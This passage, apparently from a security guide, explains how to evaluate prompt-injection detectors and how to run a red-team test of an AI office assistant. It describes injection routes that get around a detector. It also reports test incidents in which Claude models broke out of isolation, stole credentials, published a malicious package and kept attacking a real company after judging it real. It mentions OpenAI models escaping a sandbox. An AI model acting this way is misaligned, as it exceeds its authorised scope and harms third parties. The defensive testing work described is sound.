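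The assistant's owner can roughly estimate the base rate from the alarms. If reviewers confirm 7 attacks a day and the detector catches 70% of attacks, there are about 10 attacks a day. This assumes that real attacks are as easy to catch as those in the test set. Checking that assumption by hand is slow because only 3 of the 9,893 outputs that pass are missed injections. A reviewer would have to read about 3,300 outputs, on average, to find one.

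Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more attacks does. A detector that caught all 10 injections at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 9.1%, while one that still caught 7 but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would reach 41%. Screening fewer outputs can have the same effect. If only 1,000 of the daily outputs contain text from outside the company, and all the injections are among them, screening just those gives 7 real alarms and 10 false ones. The risk is misjudging which outputs an outsider can write to.

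The 1% is also an average over different kinds of text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that flagged 1.2% of harmless texts in its ordinary test set but 31% of harmless prompts that they had picked from public chat and instruction collections because they touched on security, instructions or how AI models behave. If the assistant's detector had the same weakness and 300 of the day's harmless outputs touched on these subjects, those 300 would produce 93 false alarms and the other 9,690 would produce 97. That 3% of the traffic would nearly double the total, and the company's own security staff would probably get most of the extra alarms. If Shire and Kim's detector is a guide, raising the threshold would not help much. In one training run, it gave 32% of its difficult harmless texts a score of 0.9 or more.

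### From false alarms to blocked tasks

The estimate that false alarms would stop 98 tasks a day (1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%) assumes that the false alarms are independent. This is close to the worst case, because 100 false alarms can stop at most 100 tasks. If every affected task had false alarms on all five of its outputs, only 20 tasks would stop.

The outputs in a task are not independent when they share something that sets off the detector. For example, the assistant might open an invoice, then an email that quotes it, then a folder listing that includes its title. The table shows how much this matters in Liu's replay of AgentDojo, where tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each. The middle column shows what the independence formula gives for that average, and the last column shows the observed result. Prompt Guard 1 is the predecessor of Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

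| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped if independent | Tasks actually stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |

The formula is fairly accurate at low false-positive rates but usually overestimates how many tasks are stopped at high ones, partly because task lengths vary. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but stopped far fewer tasks, so ranking the two by false-positive rate would put them in the wrong order for readers who care about how many tasks get finished.

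Even when the average false-alarm rate is correct, the false alarms can be concentrated on a few employees. If one supplier's invoice template sets off the detector, the employee who deals with that supplier loses tasks every day, while most colleagues lose none.

### How far chance could have moved a rate

If the 70% came from a test in which the detector caught 350 of 500 attacks, a different 500 attacks of the same kind would have given a slightly different rate. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, computed by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson method, which also works for rates near 0% or 100%, gives an interval of 66% to 74% for 350 of 500. If the detector had caught 35 of 50, the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would be 56% to 81%.

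The false-positive rate measured on 5,000 harmless outputs is 1.2%, with an interval of 1.0% to 1.6%. At 10,000 harmless outputs a day, that interval corresponds to roughly 100 to 160 false alarms a day.

These calculations treat every row as separate evidence. If the 500 attacks are 50 templates with ten small variations each, and the detector responds to the variations alike, the test contains about as much information as 50 attacks, and the wider interval is the right one to use. One remedy is to resample whole templates at random many times and measure how much the rate varies.

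An interval also accounts only for the chance variation in drawing more cases of the same kind. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) present AgentRedGuard, a detector that screens tool outputs, as the assistant's does. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 132 of 133 attacks (99.2%) planted in four services, including Slack and Salesforce, that they had kept out of its training. They report an interval of 97.7% to 100%, which they calculated by resampling the 133 results. Resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow when almost every result is the same. The Wilson method puts the lower end at 95.9%.

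But the two language models that wrote those attacks had also written the training attacks. When Dingeto and Leeney had two other models write attacks, the detector caught 85.5% of one set and 90.0% of the other. Both rates are well below either interval. They are still good results, and they are a better guide than 99.2% to how the detector would perform against an unfamiliar attacker.

The interval also leaves out variation from retraining. Shire and Kim trained each of their neural detectors five times, changing only the random seed. One design flagged 25% of harmless legal texts on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. The test had 250 such texts, so random choice of texts would explain a deviation of only about 3 points. For another design, the threshold that worked best on the tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs. A retrained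 detector is therefore a new version that needs its own threshold and score, even if its design is unchanged.

### When a test finds no false alarms

AgentRedGuard flagged none of 110 harmless tool outputs. The outputs came from agents doing legitimate tasks on simulated versions of the services. A test this small can fairly easily produce a false-positive rate of 0.0% even if the true rate is higher.

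If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it passes n harmless outputs without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is very close to 3/n. For 110 outputs, that is 2.7%. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless outputs would still pass a test of this size without an error one time in twenty. On the assistant's traffic, 2.7% would be about 270 false alarms a day, more than the current detector raises. AgentRedGuard may well be much better than that, but 110 outputs are too few to show it. Dingeto and Leeney report this bound themselves, along with a second result of 1 false alarm in 404 artificial outputs such as empty lists and error messages.

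Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For a detector, the equivalent question is whether the harmless set contained anything likely to cause a false alarm, because 110 copies of "Password updated." would produce the same bound, but readers would learn almost nothing about the detector.

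The 3 applies to a one-sided bound at 95% confidence. Software that computes two-sided intervals may give 3.3% for the same 110 outputs. The formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* allows other confidence levels, and at 99% the 3 becomes about 4.6. By the same rule, a test needs 300 outputs without a false alarm to support a claimed rate below 1%, and 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%.

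Two of Liu's detectors raised no false alarms on one benchmark but some on another. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, which gives a bound of 0.9%, but flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 τ-bench outputs. That rate is within the bound, but it would mean about 70 false alarms a day for the assistant. Wolf Defender flagged none of the τ-bench outputs, which gives a bound of 0.2%, but flagged 0.9% of the AgentDojo outputs. The two benchmarks format their outputs differently, and a bound calculated from one kind of text doesn't apply to another.

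Zero false alarms also means little without the detection rate, because a detector that never flags anything gets the same result. Three other guards in Dingeto and Leeney's test, Llama Guard 3, PromptGuard 2 and WildGuard, raised no false alarms on the 110 harmless outputs either, but they caught 0, 0 and 2 of the 133 attacks, respectively.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the team wants to know which of two improved versions of the detector catches more attacks. If it tests each version on its own set of attacks, it needs about 680 attacks per version to distinguish a true detection rate of 90% from one of 85%. This assumes the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the test would detect the difference 80% of the time. The number needed rises as the gap narrows, from about 200 per version for 90% against 80% to about 3,800 for 90% against 88%. With only 100 attacks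 per version, a real five-point difference would reach significance only about one time in five, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

Testing both versions of the control on the same attacks is much more efficient than testing each on a separate set. Suppose the first version catches 450 of the same 500 attacks and the second catches 435.

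| | Second version caught it | Second version missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First version caught it** | 425 | 25 | 450 |
| **First version missed it** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 435 | 65 | 500 |

McNemar's test uses only the 35 attacks on which the versions disagree, because the 465 on which they agree don't show which is better. Those 35 split 25 to 10. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least this lopsided, called the p-value, would be about 0.01 (0.017 by an exact calculation).

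An unpaired test on the same totals, 450 and 435 of 500, gives a p-value of about 0.14. It allows for the chance that one version got easier attacks, even though both versions faced the same attacks here. If two reports publish only their totals, readers can run only this weaker test, which is another reason to save the verdict on every row.

The first version's advantage is 3 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 5.3. For the assistant, that means about two more injections caught per week. The team should run the same paired comparison on harmless outputs before choosing, in case the first version catches more injections only because its threshold is looser.

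Running both methods on the same scenarios doesn't make a very small test precise. Dingeto and Leeney compared two ways of attacking on the same 96 scenarios and found a difference of 8.3 points, with an interval from −4 to +21, which includes zero.

### What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rates are harder to compare than detection rates because they also depend on the number of attempts and the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They mainly discuss jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but their argument applies equally to injections.

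In an imaginary test, one jailbreak succeeds on 65% of goals and another on 40%. The claim that the first succeeded more often in this test is descriptive, and nobody could dispute it. The claim that it would also succeed more often on other goals of the same kind is inferential, because it goes beyond the attacks that anyone ran. The claim that it is the better jailbreak is evaluative, and it requires the success rate to be a good measure of "better". Similarly, if 65% of patients in a drug trial survived three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, doctors would want to know whether the difference could be due to chance, and also what the side effects and cost were.

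For the assistant, "the detector flagged 350 of 500 attacks" is descriptive, "it flags about 70% of injections like these" is inferential, and "it is good enough to deploy" is evaluative. Intervals and p-values help only with the inferential claim.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two success rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its quantity (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails the first condition, however many patients take part.

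#### The probabilistic threat model

One proposed probabilistic threat model defines the quantity that the test estimates as the probability of success under three components. The first is the success criteria, an ideal rule that marks each response as a success or a failure for a given goal. The second is a probability distribution over goals. The third is the conditions, such as the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints.

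For the assistant, success might mean that text from a contract reaches an outside address. The attacker's goals might be 60% document theft, 30% changes to payment details and 10% nuisance messages. The attacker might be able to email staff but not see the detector's scores, and might get five attempts per goal. A team that used different proportions or allowed fifty attempts would be estimating a different quantity, even if both teams called the result "attack success rate".

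In a real test, a list of goals stands in for the distribution and a judge for the ideal rule, and either can be a poor substitute. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they thought complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. The earlier study had presented success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a failure of the models' safeguards.

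The choice of goals affects AgentRedBench too. Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which the attack had at least partly succeeded during development against Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models they tested. They say the absolute success rates are therefore upper bounds and that readers should rely on the ranking of models.

One weakness of the probabilistic approach is that attackers don't choose their goals at random. Someone who finds that payment details are easy to change will keep changing them, so an average over goals can understate the danger from that person. The framework can account for this if the report gives a rate for each goal as well as the average. It's still worth stating the distribution of goals, since readers otherwise can't tell which goals the average covers or how it weights them.

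#### The number of attempts

The number of attempts can change a success rate more than the attack method does. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 independent tries is 0.98. The 392 comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for an established one called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and then used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for judging, while GCG got one response per goal. They found that picking the response this way gave a success rate only modestly lower than counting any success among the 392. The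 comparison was therefore close to comparing the new method's chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries with GCG's chance of succeeding in one, so it cannot show which method is better.

They also tested repetition alone, sending the 160 prompts unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a setting that makes responses highly random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and the plain prompts scored 31% with one attempt. The judges differed, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable either, but a method that reports its best result from 50 attempts should at least have to beat 50 attempts with the plain prompts.

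The formula needs a separate p for each goal, and using the average can give a badly wrong result. For example, suppose two systems are tested on the same ten goals. In the first, attempts at two goals always succeed and attempts at the other eight always fail. In the second, attempts at every goal succeed 20% of the time. Both systems have a 20% success rate on one attempt, but after 49 attempts the first is still at 20% and the second is at almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Llama 2 13B Chat. Making its responses more random left the one-attempt rate at around 20%, except at the most random settings, but raised the rate after 49 attempts because it spread small chances of success over more prompts.

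AgentRedBench shows the opposite error. On 96 scenarios, a single injection succeeded 55.2% of the time, and replaying the same text up to three times raised this to 68.8%. The formula with p = 0.552 and K = 3 predicts 91%. Evidently, every repeat failed in some scenarios. Running as many attempts as a real attacker could make is safer than extrapolating from one. For the assistant, that number is large because sending another email costs almost nothing.

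#### Errors by the judge

Judges make mistakes in both directions, so they have a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of their own. If α is the true probability that an attack succeeds, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems, both with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. From these figures, the judge's TPR and FPR work out to 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that the second system was clearly easier to attack, although only the judge's errors differ.

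The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. In one study, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. When scored by ChatGPT, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

The error matters most when real successes are rare. If attacks on the assistant truly succeed 2% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but miscounts 5% of failures, the measured rate is 6.7%. More than two thirds of the reported successes would be mistakes. A team that knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

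α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the two-system example, this gives 50% for both. To use it, people have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each system by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and, where relevant, each attack method.

Using a second model as a judge is a cheaper but weaker check. Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 re-judge 178 attempts that Haiku had judged, and the two agreed on whether there was harm in 92.1% of cases. Haiku counted 92 attempts as harmful (52%) and GPT-5.4 counted 100 (56%). This agreement eases the concern that Haiku favours itself, but both judges could be making the same mistakes.

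The definition of success affected the score more than the choice of judge did. Dingeto and Leeney count partial successes, such as when an agent carries out part of an attack but omits a required phrase. Without AgentRedGuard, attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 85.7% of the time when partial successes were included and 61.7% when only full successes counted. Neither figure is a general success rate, because the scenarios were already known to work at least partly against that model.

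### Writing the result down

A score should come with enough detail for a reader to decide whether another score is comparable. For a detector, that means the version, the dataset, the threshold and how the team chose it, the number of attempts, and an interval for each rate. It should also be clear that the attacks were static, since attackers who rewrite their injections may do far better. Any precision figure needs its assumed base rate as well. For the assistant's detector, a sentence that the evidence supports would be:

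> Version 3.2 of the detector flagged 350 of the 500 static injections in test set 5 (70%, 95% interval 66% to 74%), with one attempt per injection. It also flagged 62 of 5,000 harmless tool outputs recorded from the assistant in August (1.2%, 95% interval 1.0% to 1.6%). Both results use a threshold of 0.62, which was chosen beforehand on separate data.

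## How to run a penetration test or red-team engagement on an AI system

The organisation and the testers make most of the decisions in an engagement before the first attack. They have to agree on the goal, what the testers may touch, whose permission they need and when they must stop. Suppose the company that runs the office assistant hires two testers for ten working days to try to make the assistant send a file to an outsider.

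Three official documents cover most of the procedure. NIST's SP 800-115 (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) is eighteen years old but has the fullest planning advice and a template for the rules of engagement. Control CA-8, the penetration-testing entry in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is about a page long, and NIST left it unchanged in its August 2025 update. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) binds the companies in NCSC's testing scheme. NCSC reviews the standard every autumn, so buyers should check whether version 1.1 is still current. All three documents are about ordinary IT systems, so testers have to work out what changes for an AI system.

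### Set the goal and the threat

A specific goal, such as getting a file from the contracts folder to an address outside the company, gives testers a target and a way to tell when they have succeeded, unlike "see if you can break the assistant." The attacker in this example is an outsider who can email staff and share documents with them but has no account or inside help.

NCSC requires risk owners to attend the scoping meeting, along with technical staff who know the system. For an AI system, that staff should include someone who knows which tools the assistant can call and what text the software adds to its prompt, since the network team may not know either.

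The testers should put a fake contract in the folder, with an unusual reference number and a few odd details such as a price of £41,317. They succeed if the number or any of the details reaches a mailbox they control. This makes success easy for the judge to check and puts no real contract at risk. The agreement should specify in advance whether a sharing link or a summary counts as well as the file itself.

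### Draw the scope

NIST advises listing the systems that testers may attack, and those they may not (the "exclude list"), by name and network address. Addresses don't describe an assistant well because it acts through accounts and tools, so the scope should list the accounts it uses, the tools it can call, the sources it reads and where it can send data. In this test, the scope covers two invented employees with their own mailboxes, a test folder, and the email, search, file-sharing and calendar tools. The exclude list names the payroll database, other employees' mailboxes, real suppliers and the model provider's servers.

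The most common way to spoil the test would be to limit its scope to the text that the detector screens. The assistant's detector screens tool outputs, but text can reach the model by other routes. An employee might drag a file into the chat, or the software might add the day's calendar to the start of every conversation. If the scope covers only "documents that the assistant opens", the testers can't try these routes, although an attacker would. When a customer asks for a test that won't reveal how vulnerable the system is, NCSC requires the testing company to explain the problem and propose an alternative. If the customer insists, the company has to record its advice and the customer's decision in the report.

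The organisation also has to choose whether to test the live system or a copy. NIST suggests a copy with invented data when a test could expose personal information or interrupt a service, but warns that copies usually differ from the real system in ways that hide vulnerabilities. A copy of an assistant needs the same model version, prompt, detector threshold, tool rules and permissions as the live one, and its mailboxes need to be full of plausible messages. If the planted email is the only one in the mailbox, an attack could look easier than it is. A reasonable compromise is to do most of the testing on the copy and then repeat the important successful attacks on the live assistant, using the test accounts.

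### Get written authority

The company can authorise attacks only on what it controls. NIST says if part of a system runs on someone else's network or on shared machines, the other owner usually has to consent in writing too. An AI assistant often depends on several such owners, including the model provider, cloud host, email service and perhaps the detector's supplier.

Each supplier needs to know the dates, the accounts, the kind of attack and the likely number of requests. The company should ask whether the supplier's standard terms already allow such testing and keep the answer. Permission to test a customer's own application may not cover making the model produce harmful text, and almost certainly doesn't cover testing the supplier's infrastructure. NIST notes that test traffic can look malicious to staff who monitor a third party's network. With a hosted model, the practical danger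 is that the provider suspends the company's account during the test, which also takes the real assistant offline. A separate test account reduces that risk, but it needs to have the same model version.

NIST recommends that legal advisers always take part in planning intrusive tests. They can deal with liability, confidentiality and any personal data the testers might see. NIST also suggests giving testers a one- or two-page letter that they can show to anyone who challenges them and that names a contact who can confirm it.

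### Write the rules of engagement

CA-8 requires all parties to agree to the rules before testing starts. NIST's template covers the people involved and how to reach them, the hours and location of testing, the tools, what the testers may and may not do, how they handle data, and what they report. The test team's leader and the organisation's senior management sign it.

Testing an assistant requires a few extra rules. The testers may plant text only where the two invented employees' assistants will read it, because a document on a shared drive could affect a colleague who asks an ordinary question. They need a limit on the number of requests, since a script left running overnight can use up the company's quota. If the assistant saves notes between conversations, the rules should cover how the testers will restore those notes afterwards.

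The template also asks for criteria for halting the test. In this case, the testers stop if:

- a real document leaves the company, or any message goes to an address not on the agreed list;
- planted text turns up in the mailbox or conversation of someone outside the test;
- they find an injection that they didn't write, which may mean a real attacker is at work;
- somebody changes the model, the prompt or the detector.

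A named person must be able to suspend the assistant's account at any hour, and the rules should specify who can allow the test to resume. NIST observes that when an incident occurs in an ordinary engagement, organisations often pause only the systems directly involved. For an assistant, that may mean pausing every conversation that includes the planted text, so the testers need a list of where they put it.

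### Decide what the testers know

Testers can start with only what an outsider would know, or with the assistant's full documentation. This choice affects how much they find and what they can conclude from each successful attack.

| Access | What the testers have | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsider** | The ability to email staff and share documents with them | A stranger could do this in the time available |
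| **User** | An employee's account, including the assistant's replies | An employee could do this, or someone who has taken over an account |
| **Documents** | The system prompt, the tool list and a list of what the detector screens | The weakness is real, but an outsider would first have to learn or guess what the testers know |
| **Detector scores** | The detector's score for any text they submit | The detector has a gap that a patient attacker might find without the scores |

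The main reason to give testers the documents is to save time. NIST points out that testers, unlike real attackers, work within a fixed period. An outsider could spend three months learning which tools the assistant has, but two testers with ten days would have little time left to attack it if they had to learn this themselves. The standard method in NIST's CA-8 starts from full knowledge of the system. NCSC expects customers to give testers their architecture and security documents, though testers may still examine what an attacker without them could do.

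If testers are given internal documents, some of their findings may depend on knowledge no outsider could get. To address this, the testers can record what they needed to know for each finding. It also helps to start some of the work without the documents, because testers can't forget a system prompt once they have read it. NIST puts external testing before internal testing for a similar reason.

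### Plan the ten days

NCSC tells the testing company and the customer to agree on a realistic amount of time for a thorough test. Two people can examine one assistant with four tools in ten days, but probably not every assistant in a large company.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| **1** | Record versions and settings, check the isolation, and list the ways in and out |
| **2–3** | One tester attacks as an outsider while the other studies the documents |
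| **4–7** | Both attack with the documents, beginning with routes the detector doesn't screen |
| **8** | Repeat the successes and run selected attacks with the detector off |
| **9** | Repeat the main successes on the live assistant, remove planted text and check the evidence |
| **10** | Explain the findings to the security team and hand over a draft report |

On the first day, the testers save the exact model version, the full system prompt, the detector's version and threshold, the tool permissions and the settings that control how random the model's replies are. They should compare these with the previous month's settings, because NIST warns that administrators sometimes tighten a system before an announced test and loosen it afterwards. If someone lowered the detector's threshold just before the test, for example, the detector would catch more attacks than it usually does, but it would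 also raise more false alarms.

The assistant should then stay unchanged for the ten days. If someone edits the system prompt on day 5, the results from days 4 and 6 describe different systems. Some serious weaknesses must be fixed immediately, but the testers can at least record the time of the change and rerun the attacks that worked before it.

### Check the isolation before the first attack

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests did not evaluate a security control. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

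In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated company in four runs, found the real one online and got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 read a fictional company's instructions to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under the missing package's name on PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

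According to Anthropic, as quoted in Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations*, an internal research model stopped once it recognised a real production system. Opus 4.7, however, carried on after concluding that its target was probably real, and in two of its four runs it wrongly decided that the testers had included the company on purpose. Testers therefore can't rely on a prompt that says "you have no internet access", or on the model noticing and stopping, to contain a test.

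The affected runs were also rare, with six among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. Someone who read a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found all three incidents only on 23 and 24 July. Two of the organisations didn't know until Anthropic told them.

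SC Media quotes a manager at Black Duck who recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and logging every one that the model attempts. Black Duck sells security software, so he has a commercial interest, but the advice fits these incidents. Blocking would probably have prevented them, and an automatic alert on any outside connection would have caught them far sooner than reading transcripts.

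Blocking can also fail. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media reports that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the test with packages. Any service that connects a test environment to the outside, even one used only for software downloads, is therefore a possible way out.

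An office assistant that drafts emails is much less likely to break into a stranger's database. But testers increasingly use AI agents to write and send their attacks, and those agents are in much the same position as Claude was. The assistant can also send email, and the testers are trying to make it send some to the wrong person.

On day 1, the testers should try to reach an outside address from inside the copy and confirm that the attempt fails and appears in the log. The mail server should deliver messages addressed outside the copy only if they go to the testers' own domain, and hold the rest. Invented companies in the planted documents should have domain names ending in ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them. NIST tells testers to verify before they start that every real address belongs to the organisation under test.

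Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, so the rules of engagement should name one person who checks the isolation and signs to confirm it. No agreement between a company and its testers can authorise an attack on a third party. If the isolation fails and something reaches an outside system, the testers must stop, and someone must promptly tell the system's owner.

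### Attack the whole system

NIST describes the attack as a loop in which testers look for weaknesses, exploit one, learn more about the system from the inside and look again. When testing an AI assistant, it helps to start by listing every way an outsider's text can reach the model and every way the model can send something out.

Suppose the testers find nine ways in. The detector screens six of them, including email bodies, attachments and web pages. It doesn't screen files that employees drag into the chat, the calendar summary at the start of each conversation, or notes saved from earlier tasks. There are four ways out: a new email, a forwarded email, a sharing link and a calendar invitation. That makes 36 combinations, which at ten attempts each would take 360 runs before the testers try rewording any attack. NCSC tells testers to put the greatest risks first. The 12 combinations that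 avoid the detector are a good place to start, because an attacker who finds one doesn't need to defeat the detector.

The other controls should stay on for the main test. If the testers switch off the rule on outside email to see what the detector does alone, they may report attacks that the real assistant would have stopped. But with everything on, an attack that fails doesn't show which control stopped it. The testers can find out by running selected attacks on the copy twice, with only the detector switched off the second time. The results might look like this:

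| Attack | Worked with detector on | Worked with detector off | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, in an invoice | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | The detector stops it |
| **B**, a rewording of A | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | The detector does little or nothing |
| **C**, in a web page | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Something else stops it, whatever the detector does |
| **D**, in a file dragged into the chat | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | The detector never sees it |

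If a report listed only the first column, readers could wrongly conclude that the detector stopped attack C as well as attack A. If there is time for only one of the two runs, the team should do the one with everything on, because that is the system an attacker faces.

#### Repeat the attacks

A language model's behaviour varies from run to run, so testers can learn little from a single attempt about how reliably an attack works. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row (0.8³). Testers who drop every idea after one or two failures will miss weaknesses that a real attacker would find by sending more emails.

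Testers should try each successful attack ten more times. The first success doesn't count towards the ten, since they repeat only attacks that have already worked. Before each try, they start a new conversation and restore the mailbox and any saved notes to their original state, because leftovers from an earlier try can help or hinder the next one. They should also vary what the employee asks. An attack that works only when someone types "summarise this invoice and do whatever it says" is a much smaller problem than one that works with any question about invoices.

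If an attack succeeds in 6 of 10 tries, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 31% to 83%. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the attack works reliably enough to matter, and more tries would rarely change what the company does about it.

### Capture the evidence

NIST asks for a manual log to record at least the date and time, the tester, the testing and target machines, the tool, the command and any comments. The log helps the organisation distinguish the testers' actions from a real attacker's and settle disputes about who caused damage.

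For an AI system, the log also needs the planted text and its location, the employee's request, the whole conversation, and every tool call with its inputs and output. It should include the detector's score, or a note that the detector never received the text, and the result of each rule. Without these, the security team may know that a file was leaked but not which control should have stopped it.

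To confirm whether the assistant sent the fake contract, the testers should check the receiving mailbox for the contract's reference number and match the arrival time to the tool log. The assistant's own account isn't evidence, because it can list a file as sent when the tool call failed or leave out a file that was sent.

Testers should encrypt the attack texts and keep them out of any folder the assistant can search. The same applies to draft reports that quote a working injection, because someone may well ask the assistant to summarise one.

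### Report and retest

NIST tells testers to notify the agreed contact of anything critical immediately, without waiting for the final report. NCSC requires the report to include a non-technical summary, the test dates, what was in and out of scope, and any restrictions or changes that affected the test. Each vulnerability gets a rating of high, medium, low or informational, based on its technical severity, its impact on the customer and the other controls in place. Each also needs a recommended solution, with an alternative if the full one would take too long.

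For the assistant, one finding might read:

> **Finding 3 (high).** A document that an employee drags into the chat can make the assistant attach the fake contract to a calendar invitation for an outside guest. This worked in 6 of 10 fresh attempts with all controls on. An attacker only needs to send the document and have the employee ask about it. The detector doesn't screen this route, and the rule on outside email doesn't cover calendar invitations. Log entries 212 to 221 and the received invitations show the result. The attack text is stored separately as item 14.

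The company could extend the rule to calendar invitations and send dragged-in files through the detector. It should try both changes on the copy first, then ask the testers to return.

NIST says a retest can verify a fix only if it mirrors the original test, so the testers run the same attack from the same starting point with the same requests. If the attack worked in 6 of 10 tries before the fix and in none of 10 after it, luck is a very unlikely explanation. If it worked in only 2 of 10 before, ten failures are much weaker evidence, because an attack with an unchanged 20% success rate would fail ten times in a row 11% of the time. It takes 14 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

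A retest of an AI system also needs new wordings of the attack, because a detector that the supplier has retrained on the testers' text may block only that text. If the provider has replaced the model since the first test, the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. Running the attack on the new model with the fix switched off will show whether the fix makes any difference.

### What a red-team engagement changes

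A red team would take the same goal and try to reach it on the live assistant without the security team noticing. Senior management has to know and approve. Radack's NIST bulletin, *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, adds that some organisations appoint a trusted third party to make sure defenders verify an attack is real before they launch a full response. The rules also have to cover what happens if the defenders notice, so that they don't report the test to the police or a regulator as a real breach.

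The main result is a timeline. Suppose the fake contract left at 10:14 on a Tuesday. The detector had flagged one of the red team's earlier attempts at 09:50, but the alarm sat in a queue with about 100 false ones until a reviewer opened it at 15:40. She suspended the assistant's account at 16:05, nearly six hours after the file had gone. It took until Thursday to find the planted document and check which other users' assistants had read it. The offline evaluation would count the earlier attempt as a catch because the detector flagged it, even though the response came too late to stop the file from leaving.

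Red teams can also trick staff, because an injection often works only if an employee asks the assistant about the document that contains it. A polite phone call about an unpaid invoice may be enough to get the employee to ask. NIST advises against using the results of such tests to single out individuals, so the report should describe the call without naming the person who took it.

Covert testing limits coverage. Radack notes that it takes longer and costs more, and that it doesn't find every vulnerability or test every control. A red team on the assistant might make a dozen careful attempts in two weeks and use one of the 36 combinations, because every attempt risks giving the team away. The team can't switch off the detector to measure its effect, and it can't repeat a successful attack ten times without making the intrusion obvious. It has to leave those repeats until it has told the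 defenders what it did.

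## How to read the engagement report

A penetration test or red-team engagement can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none. If the fake contract arrives in the testers' mailbox, that version of the office assistant could leak files on that date. If the testers report nothing, readers learn only that these people didn't find a way with the access and time they had.

### What a finding proves

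A single successful attack establishes a weakness if the evidence is sound. But the finding quickly becomes outdated, because the company may edit the prompt or the provider may replace the model. The UK Health Security Agency tells its teams in *Penetration testing* to repeat the test at least once a year and after any significant architectural change. For an assistant, a new model or tool should probably count as such a change.

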